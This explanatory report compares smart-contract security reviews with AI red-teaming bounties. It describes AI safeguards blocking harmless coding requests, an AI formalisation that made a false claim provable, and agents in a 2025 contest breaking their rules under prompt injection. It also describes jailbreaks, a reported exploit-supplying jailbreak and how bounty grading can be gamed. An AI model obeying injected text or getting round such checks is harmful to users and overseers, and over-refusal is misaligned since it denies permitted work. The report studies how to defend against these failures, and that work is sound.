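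If Liquid had limited withdrawals to 100 bitcoin an hour and the operators had noticed the problem within four hours, the group would have had at most 400 bitcoin instead of 3,996. The limit would also have made an honest customer wait ten hours to withdraw 1,000 bitcoin, so a team has to weigh that inconvenience against the possible loss. It could set a higher limit for customers who give notice. SideSwap acknowledged afterward that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals, and Narula reports that SideSwap returned its 4 bitcoin fee.

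Liquid also had an early warning. Some of its computers apparently ran older versions of Elements without the bug, and Narula says the ledger split at the block with the false tokens. Under the Hydra design, a disagreement between versions would have stopped the contract. A team that runs several versions of its software could at least hold large withdrawals until someone explains why the versions disagree.

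Other preparations take little work. The team can decide in advance who may pause the protocol in the middle of the night, and rehearse the pause on a test copy. Before anyone needs them, it can also publish the return address and rescue terms on a page it already controls. During the Liquid incident, Blockstream had to warn users about scammers sending fake messages and software updates. A rescuer holding $10 million and looking for its owner would be an obvious target for similar scams.

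## Choosing between paid reviewers and formal proof

Withdrawal limits and rescue terms reduce the damage from a flaw that got past every review. Before launch, a team also has to decide how to look for flaws. Suppose the lending team expects to hold $10 million. It can pay more people to attack the contract or pay for a proof that the contract follows its specification.

### What each lets the owner say

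After a proof, the team could say that recorded deposits never exceed the tokens held plus the tokens owed, for any amounts and order of deposits and withdrawals. The proof covers every case in the model, but only for this one rule. After a contest, the team could say that 200 people attacked this version for three weeks and that the problems they found were fixed. They tried only some of the possible cases, but they could also question the rule itself, the source of prices and the contract's links to other systems.

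Cork Protocol, which sold protection against a token losing its expected value, lost about $12 million through links of this kind in May 2025. According to Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026), the attacker combined three flaws. One was that Cork let people create markets but didn't properly check their settings, so the attacker created one backed by a token from another Cork market. A proof that each market keeps its own accounts correctly wouldn't rule this out.

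*What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* estimates how many of its 246 audit findings a tool could have detected. Even on optimistic assumptions, tools that run the code would have caught 57% of the failures to check input and 46% of the arithmetic flaws. They would have caught none of the three "logic" flaws, in which the code did what its developers intended but the intention was wrong. Tools have improved since 2019, but a team that misunderstands what its contract must guarantee will still give the prover the wrong rule to check.

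A contest costs the prize pool and takes a good deal of the developers' time. Most of the money spent on a proof has traditionally gone to specialists who write the rules and get the tool to handle the code. Euler, the lending protocol that lost $197 million in 2023, had two Certora engineers in-house for six months, a full person-year of work, while it built its second version, according to Euler Finance's *Securing Euler*.

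A proof is easier to repeat than a contest. After a code change, the team can run the prover again with the same rules, although new features may need new rules and a harmless change can break a proof.

Outsiders can also check a proof more fully than a contest. If the team publishes the code, the rules and the tool's settings, anyone can rerun the proof and judge whether the rules are the right ones. They still have to trust the tool and confirm that the deployed program is the one it analyzed. A contest leaves a list of reports, but Len points out that reviewers report their own hours, so the figures are unreliable. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a file without reports got a week of attention or none.

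### A worked decision

Suppose 100 contracts like this one would contain, on average, ten exploitable flaws that violate the written specification and five that lie outside it, or 0.10 and 0.05 per contract. A proof removes the first kind and leaves 0.05. A contest that catches 70% of both kinds leaves 30% of 0.15, or 0.045, so it comes out slightly ahead. If only 0.01 lie outside the specification, the proof is clearly better:

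| Flaws left per contract | 0.05 outside the specification | 0.01 outside the specification |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.150 | 0.110 |
| Proof only | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Contest only | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Both | 0.015 | 0.003 |

The contest is the better choice when the share of flaws outside the specification is larger than the share the contest misses, which is 30%. A third of the flaws lie outside in the first column, so the contest is better there. Only 9% do in the second, so proof is better. If the number of flaws inside the specification stays at 0.10, the two options are equal when the number outside is about 0.043.

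The catch rate can also change the ranking. In the first column, the contest loses its lead if it catches less than two-thirds of the flaws. In the second, it would have to catch more than 91% to win, which is a lot for any contest. The number of flaws outside the specification therefore affects the ranking most, and a successful proof gives no information about it. The team can roughly estimate this number by counting the findings from earlier audits that break no written rule. If there are more than six such findings out of 20, the contest ranks higher at a 70% catch rate. This count probably understates the strangest flaws, since it includes only those the auditors noticed.

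The calculation assumes that the proof covers the program the team deploys, that repairs add no new flaws, and that the contest finds both kinds of flaw equally well. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the contest still catches 70% of the flaws that break a rule but only half of the others, it leaves 0.055 in the first column and does worse than the proof.

Suppose also that each remaining flaw would cost the whole $10 million. For a team that already has a proof, a contest saves 0.035 × $10 million = $350,000 on average in the first column, but only $70,000 in the second, so a $100,000 contest is worth buying only in the first case. For a team that has already held a contest, a proof saves $300,000 in both cases, because flaws outside the specification don't affect that saving.

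### The Fundamental Equation of DAI

DAI is a token, designed to stay worth one dollar, that the lending protocol MakerDAO issues against collateral. Its best-known rule, the "Fundamental Equation of DAI", is that the total supply of DAI equals what borrowers owe plus the debt with no collateral behind it. In *When Invariants Aren't*, Barry and Kirstein describe how a prover showed in 2022 that this rule could fail. People had known the equation since 2018, and some believed they could prove it.

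MakerDAO's contract stores each type of debt as a number of units and a rate that grows with interest, and multiplies the two to get the amount owed. If someone borrows 110.25 DAI when the rate is 1.1025, the contract records 100 units. A setup function gives each new type of collateral a starting rate of 1, and it treats any type with a rate of zero as new. Another function can change the rate, and nothing stopped it from reducing the rate to zero after people had borrowed. The recorded debt would then be zero, and the totals would be adjusted to match. If someone ran the setup function again, the rate would return to 1 and the 100 units would become 100 DAI of debt with no DAI behind it.

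Certora's prover found a case in which running the setup function broke the equation. It couldn't determine whether the contract could ever reach the necessary starting state, so MakerDAO's engineers had to work out how that could happen. No money was at risk, because only MakerDAO's governance and contracts it trusted could call the two functions.

By then the contract had been in use for more than two years and held about $10 billion in collateral. MakerDAO's internal reviews, mock attacks, outside audits and Immunefi bounty had all missed the problem. Reviewers may have had little reason to look for it. Contest platforms assumed that administrators act honestly, so a competitor who reported this sequence might have earned nothing.

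An earlier project had also formally verified the contract, using another tool, the K Framework, to prove that individual functions met their specifications. The two functions involved could each pass such a check because the failure appears only when one runs after the other. This is a documented flaw in verified code, but a second prover found it, so it isn't evidence that human reviewers would have. People did supply the rule that covered the whole contract and recognize that the failure was real.

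### The case for testing instead

Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) uses the same discovery to argue against provers. A fuzzer runs a program on many random inputs and reports any that break a stated rule. Trail of Bits wrote the DAI equation as a rule for its own fuzzer, Echidna, which found a violation in less than a minute on an ordinary computer. Echidna also took minutes to find a flaw that Certora's prover had found in Compound V3, another lending protocol. That flaw made the contract overlook some of a borrower's collateral, so someone with enough collateral could still lose it.

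Trail of Bits had just begun selling a service that writes rules for fuzzers, and it already knew that both rules would fail. The test still shows that MakerDAO could have found the flaw without a prover if someone had written the equation in a form that a tool could check and then run the tool. Trail of Bits estimates that writing good invariants is 80% of the work.

It also gives several reasons why a proof may cover less than its owner thinks:

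- Engineers may prove a simplified copy of the code. Runtime Verification's proof for the contract that takes deposits for Ethereum's newer system covered pseudocode, an outline of the program written for people to read.
- The tool may need a summary of a complicated function, and the proof then depends on the summary being right.
- Some tools follow a loop for only a fixed number of rounds. If the lending contract pays interest to depositors one by one, the tool might check lists of up to three people and need help with longer ones.
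- The tool may run out of time, especially on code with a lot of multiplication and division. The team then has no guarantee at all.

Engineers can close some of these gaps. Category Labs began formal work on a balance check for the Monad blockchain and found bugs in the design before anyone had implemented it. Its first proof covered only a model of the check, but its engineers later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model.

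A more basic weakness of fuzzers is that they can easily miss a very rare case. The KyberSwap thief chose a trade so precisely that the price was off by about two parts in 10²². If only one input in 10²⁰ triggers a flaw, a fuzzer that tries a billion random inputs has a one in 100 billion chance of hitting it. Real fuzzers improve the odds by favoring inputs that reach new parts of the code, but a prover doesn't depend on luck. KyberSwap's calculation, though, involved the kind of arithmetic that makes provers run out of time, so a proof might have failed too.

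Trail of Bits recommends trying a prover only after fuzzing many rules, and only on parts where the team can say what a proof would add. That is good advice for a team with one engineer and a month before launch. It is weaker for a rule that protects the whole pool, because a day of fuzzing that finds no flaw, like a review that finds none, doesn't prove that there isn't one.

### Contests that pay for specifications

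If writing the rules is most of the work, a team can hold a contest to write them. Entrants write rules for Certora's prover, and the organizers score the rules by inserting faults into copies of the code, called mutants. A rule catches a fault if it holds for the original program and fails for the mutant. Certora has a tool that generates mutants, and its *Gambit* describes the share of mutants caught as a proxy for the quality of the rules.

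Code4rena's *Certora-GMX Formal Verification* (2024) reports on one of these contests, for the exchange GMX. In early 2025, Certora and Code4rena held another alongside an ordinary audit contest for Blend, a lending protocol. Certora (2025) explains that entrants earned less for a fault the more of them caught it, as with duplicates in an audit contest. If each fault carried $6,000, split equally among those who caught it, an entrant who caught one fault alone and another with five others would earn $7,000. Entrants earned considerably more if their rules exposed a real vulnerability and the judges of the ordinary contest confirmed it.

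Broad rules tend to score well. *Practical Guide to Certora Formal Verification Contests*, written by a competitor, gives an example from the Euler contest, where one high-level invariant caught all three faults that entrants could see. For the lending contract, D ≤ H + L would catch any fault in deposits, loans or withdrawals that let the recorded deposits grow too large.

The score measures whether rules detect changes to the code, so it can reward a rule that describes a flaw in the original. Suppose an entrant reads the lending contract and writes that each withdrawal must lower the record by the amount rounded down. The original code satisfies this rule. If the organizers insert a "fault" that rounds up, the rule detects it and the entrant is paid, even though rounding down was the bug. An entrant who writes D ≤ H + L finds that the original code fails, and can claim the larger reward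 for a real vulnerability. Someone who knows what the contract is for should therefore read the winning rules before the team relies on them.

A similar contest paid for proofs about the Rust programming language's standard library. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, the contest found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities but found errors in the library's specifications and documentation, including an incorrect result for one operation. Unlike an ordinary contest with no serious findings, it also produced proofs, the strongest of which rule out a whole class of errors in the functions they cover.

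### Euler's second version

Euler bought nearly everything. After the 2023 theft, its token holders set aside about $4 million for the security of the second version, roughly 2% of what the thief had taken. Euler Finance doesn't say how much went to each stage, but the available figures give some idea:

| Stage | Spending or stake | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Two Certora engineers for six months | A proof about the health of accounts |
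| Audits and other reviews | Not given separately | More than 60 reviews by more than 16 firms so far |
| Contest, May 20 to June 17, 2024 | Up to $1.25 million; $200,000 paid | 572 reports, none of them a valid High or Medium |
| Public attack on live contracts | $3.5 million in the contracts | Nothing taken in 13 days |
| Bounty, from August 21, 2024 | Top reward of $1 million at launch | 635 reports by June 2026, valid or not |

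The central proof concerned the kind of failure that caused the 2023 theft. An account is healthy if its collateral covers its loans. Veridise points out that only one function that moved users' funds in the first version failed to check this. Euler Finance summarizes the rule for the second version as requiring that an account's health not change unless its balances or the prices of its assets do. Taken literally, that would have allowed the theft, because the attacker's balance changed when they gave away their deposits. The rule has to be that an account that starts healthy stays healthy after any operation. The two rules differ by only a few words, and a prover would accept either one.

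The contest came after the proof and many of the audits. It covered about 4,900 lines of code in 28 days, close to the 30 or so that Sherlock's guidance suggests. Cantina's *Euler-v2* (2024) lists $100,000 for specifications, plus a main pool that depended on the most severe finding: $1.15 million for a High, $200,000 for a Medium and $20,000 if there were only Lows. Euler Finance says it paid $200,000 for the minor findings, well above the published amount, and doesn't explain the difference. Under the published terms, the roughly 600 entrants would have received an average of $33 each from the main pool. As with other conditional pools, some strong reviewers may have gone elsewhere, so the clean result is weaker evidence than the advertised $1.25 million suggests.

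It is also hard to tell which stage helped most. ChainSecurity's *Euler Vault Kit* notes that other auditors were working at the same time and disclosed some flaws before ChainSecurity could find them. ChainSecurity left these flaws out of its report and couldn't say whether it would have found them. Sharing findings early probably made the code safer sooner, but it meant that the overlap between auditors' findings could no longer be used to estimate how many flaws everyone missed.

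The bounty has continued since launch. Its top reward was $7.5 million at one point in 2025, according to Cantina, and $1.5 million in the June 2026 version of Cantina's *Euler-Bounty* (2024).

Buying several kinds of review helps less if they all leave out the same things. The contest excluded badly configured markets, tokens with unusual behavior, and failures or malicious behavior by the outside services that supply prices. A proof about accounts usually takes prices as given too. In the worked decision, suppose half of the 0.05 flaws outside the specification are also outside the contest's scope. Buying both then leaves 0.0325 flaws instead of 0.015. The contest alone leaves 0.0625, so it is no longer better than the proof. To cover the excluded half, the lending team would need someone to review its price source and settings, which may do more good than a second contest on the same files.

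### AI-written proofs

Until recently, formal proof was too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work, done with a company called Theorem, took a few weeks.

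The project began with existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds input to part of a library and checks that the program finishes without crashing. Anthropic and Theorem turned that check into a mathematical statement about every possible input. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 such tests, the program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a memory error or a failed internal check. This applies to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and a type of chip called RISC-V. The libraries may still have other bugs. Anthropic also published some of the proofs and the components that readers have to trust, and invited outsiders to check them.

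Most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. AI models and human experts produced the proof together. Like the Anthropic project, it deals with the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

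Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model. If the model invents nonsense, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again, whereas an engineer usually still has to spend time on an AI-written bug report. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further, arguing that cheap proofs could free software owners from racing to patch one vulnerability after another. Galois sells verification, but its argument has become stronger now that an AI agent can attack a contract for about a dollar. A thief can keep paying for attempts, and none of them can break a rule that has been proved to hold.

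The checker doesn't test whether the rule is the right one. The Anthropic project could use "the program doesn't crash" for every library, because nobody wants a crash. That rule would miss the rounding flaw in the lending contract, which never crashes while a thief drains it. Someone still has to write D ≤ H + L, and AI is less reliable at writing rules than at finding proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The AI wrote that x was a whole number. No whole number gives 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In the same way, any rule about withdrawals larger than the entire pool would hold for the lending contract if the contract never allowed such a withdrawal.

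Tolmach and Klaus, whose company also sells verification, cite several measurements of this problem. In one study, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The checker accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the originals. When leading models wrote formal models of real systems, nearly all had correct syntax, but only about 46% of their behavior matched the code. Claude's model of a program called Etcd passed every check but was essentially a copy of a specification from a well-known research paper and had little to do with Etcd. A reviewer who knew the program could have quickly noticed the mismatch. Running the model and the program on the same inputs also catches some of these errors.

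In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but doesn't feel much more confident on hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things. According to Keles, Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the Anthropic project. Nobody will read them, and nobody needs to if the checker is sound. But people do have to read the short part that specifies which program the proof covers, what it assumes and which rules it proves.

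A carelessly written specification can cancel the advantage of a cheap proof. In the second column of the worked decision, the proof leaves 0.01 flaws and the contest leaves 0.033. If an AI writes the specification and omits the rules that would have caught 0.03 of the 0.10 flaws, the proof leaves 0.04 and the contest becomes the better choice. The ranking changes once the specification misses about 23% of what it should have covered.

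The lending team could have an AI draft the specification and the proofs, and spend some of what it saves on proof work to have people attack the rules. It could publish the specification and proofs with the contest's scope, and pay at least a Medium-severity award for any harmful behavior that the rules allow. A competitor who reported the forged-price attack would then earn an award for showing that D ≤ H + L isn't enough, and the team could add a rule about prices before launch.

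## Running bounties and red-team contests on AI systems

A competitor in an audit contest who gets the code to break a rule such as D ≤ H + L can prove it with a script. AI companies also pay outsiders to attack their products, which is called red-teaming. But a tester who gets a model to give dangerous instructions can show only the text. Someone has to judge whether that text would help a criminal, and if it would, nobody can retract it.

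A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests, so an attacker can use it at every step of a project. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look harmful. Agents also face prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email hijacks the agent that reads it.

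### Defining a violation

A smart contract bounty lists harms such as stolen or frozen deposits. For chemical and biological dangers, AI companies instead set questions that the model should refuse to answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first bounty on its classifiers, in which participants had to find a single jailbreak that made the model answer all ten questions in detail. OpenAI also set ten questions in its bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five, and a winning prompt had to work in a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

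A fixed set of questions gives every contestant the same target, but it leaves things out, as a contest's scope does. A contestant who gets the AI system to fully answer four of the five questions hasn't won, although a real attacker might need only one of those answers.

Failures by agents are easier to define. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety bounty that covers prompt injections that make another user's agent leak data or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). The attack has to work at least half the time. These failures are similar to smart contract flaws because they are matters of fact, such as whether the agent sent an email. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this program and tests some of them in private campaigns instead.

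Google similarly pays AI bounties for attacks that change a victim's account or extract private data, but asks people to report harmful answers through the feedback button in the product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the button records the context and model version, which Google's staff need to diagnose the problem, and that the remedy is long-term training of the whole model. This division makes sense because a bounty works best when a report leads to a specific repair, but it leaves people with little financial reason to look for harmful answers in Google's products.

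Companies also need a way to grade jailbreaks. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could learn of it. Staff may raise the grade but not lower it.

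The grade can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now get a zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The rounding flaw in the lending contract went from harmless to critical when the team added a more valuable token. In both cases, the owner has to regrade old reports when circumstances change.

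A company shouldn't use the scale to set rewards without changing it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. That is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but if rewards depended on the score, a finder could earn more by publishing a jailbreak before reporting it.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common rating system for AI jailbreaks, modeled on the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. If companies adopt it, customers may be able to compare one company's "High" rating with another's, which they can't do with Code4rena's and Sherlock's ratings.

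### Granting access

Anyone can copy a smart contract and attack the copy in private. To attack a commercial AI model, a tester has to send every attempt to the company that runs it, so the company decides who may try.

Anthropic has used this control to run bounties before launch. It gave invited researchers early access to a safeguard it hadn't yet deployed, and later did the same with an updated version. These bounties resemble an audit contest on frozen code because a flaw does no harm if the company fixes it before release.

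To join OpenAI's biology bounty, testers must submit an application with their name, affiliation and experience, then sign a nondisclosure agreement. Vetting makes the company less likely to train and equip an attacker, but it also keeps out talented newcomers. The nondisclosure agreement makes it harder for outsiders to check what the program found.

The company also gets a record of every failed attempt, so unlike the organizer of an audit contest, it can count how often people attacked each kind of safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) includes in its total only queries from users who had more than 5% of their requests blocked, to exclude people who were using the program for something else. That filter would also exclude anyone skilled enough to avoid the classifier almost every time, so an organizer should read the excluded users' conversations before discarding them.

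### Paying

A bounty on a smart contract can offer 10% of the funds at risk, but a jailbreak puts no particular sum at risk, so AI companies pick a round number. Anthropic's first classifier bounty offered up to $15,000. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal biology jailbreak and raised that to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Google's AI program has a top base reward of $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek. Multipliers can raise it to $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

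These are small sums for the work involved. Participants in Anthropic's first classifier bounty spent more than 3,000 hours on it, so even if one of them had won $15,000, the group would have earned at most $5 an hour. Participants in the public demonstration that followed earned $55,000 for about 3,700 hours, or roughly $15 an hour. Many people evidently take part for the challenge, the reputation or the cause, but a company that relies on them can't assume the best attackers are among them.

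Doubling the prize helps somewhat because it halves the chance of winning that a researcher needs to break even. Someone who values a week's work at $2,000 needs an 8% chance of winning $25,000, but only a 4% chance of winning $50,000. Google's 2024 reward increase seemed to bring in more of the most valuable bugs, which gives some support for raising the top prize. OpenAI may also pay smaller awards for partial wins, but only at its discretion. A published award for each question would give people a reason to continue when answering the full set looks out of reach, as a planted flaw does in a software bounty.

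The cost of a successful attack is a useful guide to whether a safeguard is ready for a bounty. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests by the research group FAR.AI on four leading models, which measured what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. A company that offered $25,000 for a flaw that cheap to find would pay more than 80 times the cost of finding it. It should do the cheap testing itself first, just as a protocol should have a private audit before a contest.

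### Grading

A program can check a report of a drained contract by looking at the attacker's balance. For jailbreaks, Anthropic had another language model compare the answer with one from a model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the score of the unguarded model's answer.

A threshold of half the details is somewhat arbitrary. Those details could be useless without the other half, or they could include the one step that a criminal couldn't find elsewhere. The comparison also measures detail rather than accuracy, so if the unguarded model gets a step wrong and the jailbroken one repeats the mistake, the grader may award points for an instruction that would fail. Nobody can test the instructions by following them, so the company needs a human expert to assess the most serious reports.

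The grader can also malfunction. In the public demonstration, it refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. That rate is low for a benchmark, but in a contest with four winners, a single wrong grade can change who gets paid. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven questions and failed the eighth.

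People then had to decide what "universal" meant. Four participants answered all eight questions. The judges accepted one jailbreak as universal, called another borderline because the participant had to feed in parts of one answer and rewrite the prompt for some of the other questions, and rejected the remaining two. An organizer could therefore report one, two or four successes from the same records, depending on the definition used.

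Chance also affects the grading of attacks on agents. Suppose a hijacking attempt works 40% of the time, below OpenAI's threshold of 50%. If the company tests it ten times, there is a 37% chance that it will work at least five times and pass. With 100 tests, that chance falls to about 3%. The terms should specify how many times the company will run each attack. A finder who knows that it will run only ten tests has a reason to submit weak attacks.

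### Removing duplicates

Code4rena treats two reports as duplicates if one fix would resolve both. This test works because an engineer can read the contract and see the cause. With an AI model, how alike two jailbreaks look may not show whether they exploit the same weakness or need separate repairs.

A company can test whether two jailbreak reports have a common cause by training its safeguard against one and then trying the other. If the second attack stops working, they probably do. But a crude fix can make unrelated reports look like duplicates. A classifier that blocked every chemistry question would stop all the chemical jailbreaks, just as pausing a contract stops every attack on it. The company should therefore count two reports as one only if the fix still allows ordinary requests.

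The Chao1 estimate of unreported flaws doesn't mean much unless judges group jailbreaks reliably, because using broader categories can change the estimate considerably.

Winner-takes-all prizes avoid the problem because they pay only the first successful entrant. But they discourage others from submitting different jailbreaks after someone has won, and the company needs to know about those jailbreaks too.

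### Fixing and retesting

The lending team can fix its contract by rounding up and then prove that the fix works for every withdrawal, but an AI company can usually only make an attack less likely to succeed.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days after imposing them. Anthropic re-released the model with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

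If each remaining attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs, and it can investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifier. Even so, no competent auditor would accept a smart contract fix that blocked only 99% of malicious withdrawals.

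The fix also made things worse for honest users, because the new classifier blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic deliberately blocks some safe requests to catch more of the dangerous ones, and it does this more with Fable 5 than with earlier models. A retest therefore has to include ordinary requests as well as the original attack and variations on it, because otherwise a company could pass by refusing everything.

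Engineers can reduce this drawback over time. The prototype in Anthropic's first classifier bounty resisted every participant but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's newer system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the previous system.

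AI systems have no equivalent of a whitehat rescue. A bot that intercepts stolen tokens can send them back, but once a model has given someone a dangerous answer, that person can copy it. The company can still close the account and update the classifier before others use the same method, which is closer to pausing a contract than to recovering the money. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't do either for copies that people have downloaded. Its position is then much like that of the researchers who could only advise Tornado Cash users to withdraw.

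### What the main programs have found

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. Its first classifier bounty had 183 active participants over two months, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, based partly on a survey of participants. In the public demonstration of February 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a guarded model. The safeguards held for five days, and the four winners got through on the sixth and seventh.

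The newer classifiers did better. In 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says that the US and UK governments and private groups also found no universal jailbreak after spending thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The company still suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance.

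Contests on agents have produced far more successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan hosted in spring 2025. Participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios, such as handling money or private records. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (3.3%) got an agent to break its rules. For most of the forbidden behaviors, nearly every agent complied within 10 to 100 attempts.

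| Program | People and effort | Result | Money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifier bounty | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 offered | Finished |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | 339 people, over 300,000 chats | Four passed, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 paid | Finished |
| Anthropic's tests of newer classifiers | 198,000 attempts, over 1,700 hours | One high-risk vulnerability | Not stated | A separate HackerOne program takes Fable 5 jailbreaks |
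| OpenAI's biology bounty | Vetted applicants | Not stated | Top reward $50,000 | Private and ongoing since July |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Open to the public | Not stated | Not stated | Launched in March |
| Google's AI bounty | Open to the public | Not stated | Over $890,000 paid in 2025 | Launched in October 2025 |
| Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest | 1.8 million attempts | Over 60,000 successes | Prizes for participants | Finished, with more contests since |

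The 3.3% and the single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts aren't comparable, because the agents' tasks were much broader and most of the agents lacked such specialized protection. Given the gap, though, a company probably shouldn't treat good results on weapons questions as evidence that its agents are safe to use with a customer's email.

Google paid $17.1 million for bugs in 2025, about 5% of it for AI flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. One invitation-only event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is around $5,700 per report, and the event may account for almost half of the year's AI payments. In October 2026, Google suspended its separate bounty for open-source software because it was receiving so many AI-written reports (Poireault, 2026, *Google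 Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

OpenAI announced its larger biology reward without saying how many people had taken part in earlier rounds or whether anyone had won. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the company doubled the reward because the safeguards had withstood earlier attempts or because too few people had tried.

By December 2026, Gray Swan had run 19 public competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests new models with attacks from these competitions, and counts 8.5 million red-teaming conversations in all. A protocol's developers can likewise keep every past exploit as a test, but jailbreaks go out of date faster because companies train their models to resist known attacks.

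### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts on a model and all of them fail. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

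The success rate is therefore probably no higher than about 0.1%. For any large number of failures n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

A success rate of 0.1% can still be a problem because attackers can try many times. At that rate, 693 attempts give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker who tries 1,000 times has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once, testers would need about 300,000 failed attempts in a row.

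With one success in n attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 4.74/n. For the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's 198,000 attempts, that gives about one in 42,000. But the calculation applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made, and it assumes those attempts were independent, which they clearly weren't. The testers averaged one attempt every 31 seconds over 1,700 hours, which is too fast for each to be a new idea. Many must have been small variations on earlier attempts or generated by programs.

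Repeating the same ideas can greatly reduce the information a contest provides. If 30 people each try one idea 100 times, and an idea either always works or never does, they have made 3,000 attempts but tested only 30 ideas. If every attempt fails, the upper bound on the share of ideas that work is 9.5%, almost a hundred times higher than the 0.1% they would get from testing 3,000 different ideas.

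### Attackers who learn and choose

The formula also assumes that the thousandth attempt is no better than the first. In practice people learn which parts of an attack worked and build on them. Suppose an attacker has to solve eight problems in turn, and each attempt has a 1% chance of solving the current one. The chance of having solved all eight rises slowly and then very quickly. The last column shows what someone would predict after 300 attempts if they assumed a constant rate:

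| Attempts | Chance that the attacker has succeeded | Prediction from a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 800 | 55% | 3% |
| 1,200 | 91% | 5% |

Anthropic's demonstration followed this pattern. If Anthropic had stopped it after five days, it could have reported that hundreds of people had failed to pass all eight questions. Two days later, four had passed. Participants had an advantage over criminals because the automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, but criminals have more than a week. Anthropic announced its prizes only on the third day, so the prize money, as well as learning, may have contributed to the late successes.

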